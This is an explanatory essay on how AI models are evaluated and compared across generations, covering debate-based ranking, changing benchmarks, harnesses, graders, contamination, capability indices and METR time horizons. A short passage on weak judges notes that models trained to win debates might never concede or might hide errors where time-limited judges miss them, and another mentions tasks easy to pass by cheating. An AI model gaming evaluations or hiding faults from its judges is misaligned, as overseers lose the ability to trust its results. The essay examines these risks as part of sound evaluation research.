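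In one example from the paper, an answer about a type of mathematical operator called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the "trace norm". For an operator with eigenvalues 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, while the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The questioner pointed out the error and the answerer conceded. GPT-3.5, one of the judges, wrote that the criticism was valid and then voted against it. Every other judge whose vote appears in the paper upheld the criticism.

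### Ranking the models

Marro and colleagues can't label questions as easy or hard in advance, so they estimate difficulty from the results. Each answerer *b* has a strength β_b, and each questioner *a* has a strength α_a. Each question *i* also has its own adjustment δ_{a,i}, because a questioner's questions aren't all equally hard. The probability that the answerer wins is

1/(1 + exp(−(β_b − α_a − δ_{a,i}))).

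If the answerer's strength is 1.5, the questioner's is 0.5 and the adjustment is 0, the answerer wins about 73% of the time. If the question is harder than usual, with an adjustment of 1, the chance falls to 50%. The program finds the strengths and adjustments that best fit all results, while pulling extreme estimates towards zero so that a few lucky wins don't count too much. The answerer's strength is the main score. Marro and colleagues warn against treating the questioner's strength as a general ability, since it depends on the prompts and other details of the game.

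The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and the other seven models had to answer each one. Weaker models got up to five attempts to write a valid question, but GPT-3.5 still managed it in only 8 of the 44 areas. The table shows the outcomes of the 2,464 pairings of a question with an answerer.

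| What happened | Pairings |
|---|---|
| The question was invalid | 567 |
| The answerer failed to produce an answer | 78 |
| The questioner accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The model judges unanimously upheld a criticism | 566 |
| The model judges unanimously rejected a criticism | 10 |
| A person decided | 44 |

(The published counts add up to two more than the total.)

People therefore had to decide only about 7% of the criticisms of answers. They ruled on 186 claims in total, including disputes over whether questions were valid and claims from preliminary experiments. The judging took about 90 person-hours, or roughly half an hour per claim if that figure covers all of them, far less than the weeks experts spent on each FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. The judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and they could use AI models and skip questions outside their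 competence. The models cost about $2,300 to run.

### How good are the rankings?

The resulting scores correlate well with the same models' results in three mathematics contests, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). The scores also correctly predicted 92% of the results that the team had held back, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win.

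These correlations are less impressive than they sound because the eight models differ so much. Marro and colleagues describe three tiers: four leading models close together at the top, then three smaller or older ones, then GPT-3.5. A method that got only the tiers right and ordered the models within each tier at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the true order. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can distinguish a leading model from one that is years old, but not that it can rank the leading models, which a replacement for saturated benchmarks would have to do.

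An answer can also survive criticism and still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. In 63% of the valid pairings, the answer counted as correct because the questioner, a single model, accepted it, and no judge or person looked at it. A weak questioner will miss errors. The ranking model partly allows for this, because it treats a questioner that accepts almost everything as one with easy questions, which benefit all the answerers. It can't allow for a model whose mistakes are unusually hard to spot. Such a model would gain an unfair advantage here, as it would with human graders.

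Planting known mistakes would again help evaluators estimate how many errors get through. But all the models might share a misconception, and then no critic would flag it. Stronger future critics might also overturn answers that today's critics accept, so scores could change without any change in the models being tested.

### Can weak judges keep up?

Marro and colleagues also asked whether their method would still work if the models became much better than their human judges. Nobody can test that directly, so they used weak models as judges in place of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agreed consistently with the human verdicts, even though both were much worse at mathematics than the best models they were judging. Rankings based on the weak models' verdicts were almost identical to those based on people's, with rank correlations of at least 0.98.

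The idea is good, but the test is weaker than the result suggests. If a weak model replaces people only as the final judge of answers, it decides 44 of 1,897 results, or about 2%, so its decisions could hardly have changed the rankings. The comparison also needed human verdicts, so it covers only claims that people could settle, and the human judges could skip the ones they didn't understand. The test shows that a weak judge can often reach the same verdict as a person on these claims, but not that either would be right about a claim that is too hard for people.

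The debates may also have been easier to judge than future ones would be. When the answerer concedes, as it did in the example about norms, the judge hardly needs any mathematics. The models hadn't been trained to win these debates. If developers started to compete on them, they might produce models that never concede, or that hide their errors where a judge with limited time won't find them. Marro and colleagues list undetectable errors among the risks of their approach. A better test would be to train models to defend wrong answers whose faults the evaluators already know.

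All the questions were mathematical, and mathematics now has the strongest alternative to human checking. Nobody has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but people don't have to take Claude's word for them, because they only need to trust the statement and the checkers. The proof shows that Marro and colleagues were too pessimistic when they argued in February 2026 that if a formal proof is too long to inspect, people have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

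Marro and colleagues' other objection, that many tasks can't be put into a formal language, still holds. Their method might be most useful for these tasks, provided that wrong answers contain errors a critic can point to. An invented citation in a legal memo is such an error, because anyone can check that the case doesn't exist. But if a memo recommends the weaker of two reasonable strategies, a critic may not be able to show that any single line is wrong.

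## Why are scores from different model generations hard to compare?

To measure progress, people have to compare models released months or years apart, and other things have usually changed in that time too. Suppose last year's class averaged 14 out of 20 on a teacher's algebra test and this year's class averages 17. The new pupils may be better at algebra, but the teacher may also have set easier questions, allowed calculators or marked more generously, and some pupils may have seen last year's paper. AI evaluators face all of these problems, and sometimes they can't run the older model on the new test.

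### Old and new models take different tests

In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) used only published scores to try to work out how far India's AI models are behind the frontier. Sarvam-105B, one of the strongest Indian models, scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The four frontier models in the comparison, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had no published score on either test.

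The tests that both groups had taken show a large gap. Sarvam-105B scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.1% for the best frontier model, and 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against 64.7%. Without those shared tests, a reader might take the near-perfect mathematics score as a sign that India had caught up. Missing scores can also make a model look worse than it is. No Indian developer had published results on the newer tests of agents that repair software, but their models may still be able to repair software.

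Saturation is the obvious reason for leaving out MMLU and MATH-500, but Agarwal and Jain warn that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of its cost, for strategic reasons or to present a model favourably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 "as always somewhat selected".

Selective reporting usually makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose a new model is really two points better than the last one on each of ten benchmarks, but each measured gain varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer publishes only the five largest gains, they will average about 4.2 points.

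Evaluators can fill the gaps by running older models on newer benchmarks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks with checkable outcomes, and its leaderboard covers several generations of models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists the cost of a run on the first edition as $21 for GPT-6 Luna at the low end and $4,340 for Claude Fable 5 at the high end. That is affordable for a few models, but older ones may score so low that the results are of little use. On one group of tasks, 21 of the 45 combinations of model and harness completed none.

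They can also keep running new models on old tests. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench, a test of following instructions, although it dropped the test from its main index in June because the scores no longer separated the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Reusing old tests is inexpensive, but it hides progress once new models score as high as the test allows. The best tests for comparing two generations are hard enough to challenge the newer models but not too hard for the older ones, as GPQA Diamond was for Sarvam-105B and its frontier rivals.

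### The test changes under a familiar name

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Version 5.0 has nine benchmarks, none of them carried over unchanged from version 4.0. Five were new, including tests of office projects, business software and long PDF documents. The other four were revisions or successors of earlier tests, such as HLE-Diamond, the refined form of Humanity's Last Exam. The tests dropped from version 4.0 include GPQA Diamond and a version of GDPval.

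Two of these versions came out within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's launch in September. The table combines scores from *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, with figures from OpenAI and Artificial Analysis.

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | About 51 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |

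Although none of the three models had changed, Fable's five-point lead over Astra disappeared, and Astra's lead over Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, grew from 0.3 points to 6.

Harder tests in the new versions lowered scores, which hides progress. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, released in January. Anyone who compared that with the top score of 53 in September would think the best models had hardly improved in eight months.

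A new version of a benchmark can also make progress look larger. If evaluators replace tests on which two models tie with tests on which they differ, the measured gap between the models will grow. This may be because the old tests were saturated and hid a real difference, or because the new ones happen to suit the newer model.

The remedy is to score the same models on both versions of the index. Artificial Analysis updates its listed models' scores when it changes the index, so readers can compare two models within one version. Scores from news reports at each model's launch may come from different versions. Readers can't convert between versions by adding a fixed number of points, because between 4.1.1 and 4.3, Fable 5.1 lost about 13 points and Sol about 14, but Astra lost only 8.

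Updating less often would help too, but then the index could no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back changes to keep the index stable through several big launches, then decided frontier models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

Scores on a single benchmark can also be hard to compare when they come from different versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to The Decoder, and 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis ran it. A reader who missed the version numbers would think the model had become much worse.

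The name GDPval now covers at least three tests. Human professionals grade the original, while AI models grade GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs. The third, GDPval v2, is an internal OpenAI test that draws on longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on v2. Those two scores are comparable because both models took the same test, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison or convert the result to the original GDPval's scale.

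### The models run under different conditions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks that used a fallback model, which takes over when, for example, the first model refuses a request. Astra ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort, and Fable at its maximum.

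Astra's 5.5-point lead was on the measure that gives partial credit. On the stricter measure, the share of tasks completed in full, Snorkel AI lists 47.5% for Astra and 46.9% for Fable. These rates correspond to 58 of 122 tasks and 53 of 113. Fable's rate on all 122 tasks would have been 43.4% if it had failed all nine excluded tasks and 50.8% if it had completed them all, so we can't tell which model would have completed more.

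The partial-credit lead is safer, assuming both sets of figures come from the same runs. Fable's partial-credit average must be at least its 46.9% pass rate, so full marks on the nine tasks would have raised that average by at most four points.

Effort settings are harder to adjust for, because more effort usually improves a score but also raises the cost. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals, at 62, at "xhigh".

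The harness can matter as much as the model. In Snorkel AI's results for the first edition of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 13.5% and 21.1% of the tasks across five harnesses at the same effort setting. This 7.6-point range is as large as the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra within a single harness.

A much larger effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score in both harnesses, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's later figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

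| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and condenses long records instead of cutting them. On the benchmark's public games, these two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

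Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness, compared with 92 points higher in OpenAI's comparison. The harness also affects how much later progress shows up in the scores. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points in the standard harness but only 0.1 in the other, where it was already near the maximum. An older model with a better harness can also catch up with a newer one. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

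OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use, because a generic harness can make a capable model look weak. ARC Prize wants a shared, minimal harness so that models from different companies face the same conditions. OpenAI's approach better shows what users can get from a product, while ARC Prize's better isolates how much the model itself has improved. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. The extra run is expensive, since Astra's best results cost about $26,000 in the shared harness and $19,000 with the product settings.

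Scores are also hard to compare when models get different numbers of attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The gap is 30 to 33 points if both models get the same number of attempts, but 43 points if Astra gets four and Sol gets one.

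Testing only the newer model under better conditions overstates progress, while testing it within the limits of an old harness can hide progress. Publishing the settings takes almost no effort and lets readers spot such differences, as long as the developer also records later changes. The Next Web reports that a Fortune investigation found OpenAI had altered five figures in its Astra announcement after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

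### The grader changes

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three older model graders with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on its index moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The update also included a new version of a customer-service test, so the change of grader may not account for the whole increase. On this version of the index, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 0.3 points apart, a difference that a change of grader could easily produce or conceal.

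Switching to better graders can raise some models' scores and lower others. The graders in an earlier example passed 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Suppose their replacements pass 95% and 10%. If 95% of a model's answers are good, its score will rise from 86.5% to about 91%, but if only half are good, its score will fall from 55% to 52.5%. Whether the switch inflates or hides progress depends on which models the evaluator regrades.

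A score is even harder to interpret when the grader and the test change together. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1932 on GDPval-AA. A week later, the same model scored 1818 on version 2 of the test. The company had introduced a panel of three model judges, but it had also let agents work for longer and reset the scale so that human experts scored 1000. We can't tell from the two ratings how much of the drop came from the new judges.

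The remedy is to store every response and have the new grader mark the old ones again. Artificial Analysis did this for all its models in November, after CritPt's developers improved the marking of their physics benchmark. Regrading takes little compute with a model grader because the models being tested don't have to run again. Human graders would need as much time to mark the old responses as they did the first time, which for GDPval could mean about 2,000 hours per model.

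Evaluators could instead keep the same grader for every generation. Artificial Analysis, for example, still uses GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench replies. This keeps the marking consistent, but the grader may be much weaker than the newest models and misjudge their best answers. This approach also works only while the grader remains available. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two Google graders after Google withdrew support for them. One was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from only the previous September.

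### Old models disappear

Models can become unavailable too. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 of its index in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, but nobody could use it. It was available again by September. An evaluator running a new benchmark during such a gap, or after a permanent withdrawal, can't include the missing model.

Losing access to older models tends to hide long-run progress. Suppose four generations of a model would score 5%, 20%, 40% and 60% on a new benchmark. If the first two can no longer be tested, the record starts at 40% and shows an improvement of 20 points instead of 55.

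The same model name can also refer to versions with different capabilities. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Fable 5 during Snorkel's evaluation, and that a second run might not get the full model either. If Fable 5's score of 25.7% is too low for that reason, later models will look like a bigger improvement than they are.

Open-weight models avoid much of this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the files and run them years later. Artificial Analysis chose an open Qwen model to play the customer in one of its tests partly so the same version would stay available. Evaluators depend on the developer to keep old versions of closed models available. A company could keep them running for researchers, but that uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

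Stored responses are a cheaper substitute for continued access to an old model. Evaluators can regrade them with a corrected answer key or a different grader, but can't use them to find out how the model would have answered a new question. Evaluators could partly prepare for this by testing each model, before it is withdrawn, on a reserve of unpublished questions that are too hard for it at the time. They would be paying for a run in which the model fails nearly everything, but it would give them a baseline for measuring its successors.

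### Newer models may have seen the answers

Contamination becomes more likely as a benchmark ages, and it favours newer models, because a model can't have learned answers that were written after its training. Suppose an older model can solve 60% of the items and a newer one 70%. If the newer model has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the items, chosen at random, it will score 0.9 × 70% + 10% = 73%, and its improvement will look like 13 points instead of 10.

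Testing models on new items of the same kind can reveal the problem. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new set from 20 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. On the new set, Astra scored 39.0%, while Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length.

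Contamination may account for some of that drop, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI says some might be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. There is also no sign in the results that contamination had favoured the newer model. If it had, Astra's lead should have shrunk on the fresh items, but it grew from 21.5 points to at least 27.5. However, Astra had reached the maximum score on the old set, which limited its lead there.

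Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of such tests in its index from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. But to test a closed model, evaluators usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers.

Agents' Last Exam also replaces some of its tasks. About every six months, it releases a new public set and retires old tasks, while hidden tasks determine the official scores. Experts have to keep supplying new tasks. Because a higher score could come from a better model or an easier set, the organisers also have to run some older models on the new tasks, which they can do only while those models are available.

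## Can results from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Evaluators can sometimes compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Examiners do the same with school tests and call it linking. Suppose a teacher writes a new algebra test, and ten pupils sit both the old test and the new one. They average 14 out of 20 on the old test and 11 on the new one, so the new test seems to be about three marks harder. A pupil who scores 12 on the new test would probably have scored about 15 on the old one. The teacher could also link the tests by repeating some of the old questions in the new one.

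Adding three marks stops working near the top of the scale, because a pupil with 19 on the new test would get 22 out of 20 on the old one.

### From scores to abilities

Item response theory avoids this problem by measuring ability on a scale that has no top. It is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. In a common version, someone with ability *C* answers an item of difficulty *D* correctly with probability

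1/(1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))).

This is close to the formula that Marro and colleagues used to rank models by their debates. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, α, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. With α = 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units above. With α = 2, the chance is already 88% at one unit above.

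The same formula can describe a whole benchmark if we treat the score as the probability of success. Here are four models and two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have α = 1, and the evaluator has set the old one's difficulty at 0.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – | −1 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | – | 88% | 4 |

Model B's 73% on the old benchmark gives it an ability of 1. Its 27% on the new benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. Model C's scores give the same difficulty. Model D is two units above the new benchmark's difficulty, so its ability is 4, five units higher than A's, although A and D have no test in common. The formula also predicts that D would score about 98% on the old benchmark, which an evaluator can check if D is still available.

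Real scores never fit this neatly, so a program has to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the scores at once.

### Why saturation spoils the link

In the example, B and C had plenty of room to score higher on the old benchmark. The link is much weaker when the shared models score near 100%. With α = 1, a model that scores *s* has an estimated ability ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) units above the benchmark's difficulty. Going from 50% to 51% raises the estimated ability by 0.04 units, but going from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.42, about ten times as much.

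Small faults in a saturated benchmark can therefore cause large errors in the estimates for other benchmarks and models. Suppose a model should score 98% on the old benchmark, but the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions. The model scores about 95%, and its estimated ability falls from 3.9 to 3.0. If this is the only model that took both benchmarks, and it scored 50% on the new one, the new benchmark's estimated difficulty also falls from 3.9 to 3.0. Every model that took only the new benchmark is then rated 0.9 units lower because of errors in the old benchmark's answer key.

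Chance also affects ability estimates more when scores are near the maximum. With 100 items, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.2 units at a score of 50% and 0.7 at 98%. At 98%, an evaluator would need almost 13 times as many items to get the same precision as at 50%. Scores near zero have the same problem, so the best models for linking two benchmarks are those with middling scores on both.

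### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. It uses the formula above, with one capability for each model, and treats each benchmark as one item with a difficulty and a discrimination. Models can have missing scores, as A and D did in the example.

Gregory Lewis, who has written a long critique of scales like this one as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, said in August 2026 that the data covered about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. The typical model had been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The links between AI benchmarks therefore rest on far less data than a school examination board might have from hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

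The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a model that scores 150 isn't 50% more capable than one that scores 100. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving every α also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore has to choose the numbers by convention. It first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and after a change of scale the same model scored 150.

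Comparing the index's points with another measure can give them some meaning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

A single capability number works well if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is broadly, but not completely, true of AI models. Epoch AI found faster progress on this index, a separate index for mathematics and METR's time horizon, but found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models take WeirdML without external tools, and developers haven't recently focused their training on that setup, which might explain the difference. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

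If progress differs between subjects, the index depends on which subjects the benchmarks cover. Suppose models gain four units a year in mathematics and two in everything else. An index that gives mathematics half the weight will rise by three units a year. If developers then publish enough new mathematics benchmarks to raise that weight to 80%, the index will rise by 3.6 units a year, although models are improving no faster than before. The index can also give two models similar scores when they differ a lot in practice, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did on Epoch's own work.

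### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of one of the company's model reports, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these results to Epoch's public data, but the two sets have few scores in common, so the link between them is weak. Anthropic's index scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

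To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its models' index scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and compares their slopes. METR reported such a comparison on 5 November 2026, after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In METR's graph, the later line rises 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

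The choice of models affects this ratio. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says these unreleased models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise rose at their old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Both accounts include a real speed-up, but they would lead to different forecasts because a one-off jump doesn't continue.

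METR is also less certain about progress in general than about the index. Infobae reports that METR estimates progress on well-defined tasks to be roughly twice as fast as before, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Outsiders can't examine the data closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

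Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The index alone can't show whether the company has, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two.

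### Using human time as the scale

METR's time horizon bases the difficulty of each task on how long skilled people take to complete it. If two benchmarks both have these completion times, their tasks can be put on one scale, measured in hours, even if no model has taken both.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. They range from single steps that take a person a second to projects of more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the model's results, on which the chance of completing a task that takes people *t* hours is

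1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The program estimates *h* and β for each model. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one. With the same horizon and β = 0.5, the model reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

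The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

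The human times are also uncertain. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task as a new freelancer would, without knowing the project. Someone who already knew it would finish sooner. Times also vary from person to person. METR (2026) estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a human baseline, 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four.

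### How much does the trend depend on the tasks?

METR has used three sets of tasks. It published the first, TH1, in March 2025 and replaced it with TH1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 (METR, 2026). Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to pass by cheating.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
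| Those with times from people | 6 | 5 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the TH1 results for the oldest models and combined them with the new ones. The estimated doubling time for the trend since 2023, which used only new results, fell by about a fifth.

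The effect is larger for some pairs of models. On TH1, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, 26 times as long. On TH1.1, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, so GPT-5's was 61 times as long. METR also changed the software that runs the models, but this made little difference on the new tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

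*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. That is close to the 4.3 months (131 days) on TH1.1. But the horizons are about three to seven times as long as METR's: 24 minutes for GPT-4, 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Two sets of tasks can therefore give fairly similar rates of progress but very different time horizons for the same model.

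METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A 2026 METR note by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors puts the horizon for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models are poor at reading the screen.

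The same author considers the long-run rate more reliable than any single model's horizon. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time is wrong only if the proportional error changes with task length. Suppose a horizon appears to grow from one hour to 16 in a year, which is four doublings, but METR has overestimated the human times for the long tasks by a factor of two. The true horizon at the end is eight hours, and the doubling time is four months instead of three. This could happen because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1.

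### When the hard tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, weeks after TH1.1. METR's best estimate of the model's horizon was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours, although the suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

The interval is this wide because the model fails few of the tasks. The horizon is where success falls below 50%, and Opus 4.6 was still completing many of the longest tasks. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing tasks from the suite at random, with repeats, and refitting the curve. Suppose there are only five very long tasks and the model can do three of them. In about 8% of the draws, all five picks will be tasks it can do. Those draws contain no failures on very long tasks, so the fitted curve stays high at that end and the horizon may come out at several days.

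With so little data at the long end, choices about the analysis also matter more. METR tried several alternatives for Opus 4.6:

- Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 9. Giving the model extra credit ought to raise its horizon. But the occasional failures on easy tasks had forced the program to fit a shallow curve, which stayed above 50% for longer.
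- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
- A rough correction for errors in the human times reduced it to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. Errors tend to inflate horizons near the end of the suite because the tasks that look longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated.

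All three results are still inside the interval. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on this suite.

METR released its third set of tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks should take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

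A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, is almost exactly what METR had found for models since 2024 on TH1 and longer than the 89 days on TH1.1, so it isn't evidence of a new speed-up in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, had already described the pace as tenfold a year.

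Comparing the new 27-hour horizon directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier would also be a mistake. That comparison gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would suggest that progress had slowed sharply. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 3.7 months. Retesting Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would give a much better comparison than either calculation.

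### Does a scale have equal units?

Even with perfect data, it is hard to say whether progress is accelerating, because scales that put models in the same order can give different answers. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, its successor a year later has four hours, and the next a year after that has nine. In hours, the gains are three and then five, so progress is speeding up. In doublings, the gains are 2 and then about 1.2, so progress is slowing down. If we take square roots, the horizons become 1, 2 and 3, and progress is steady.

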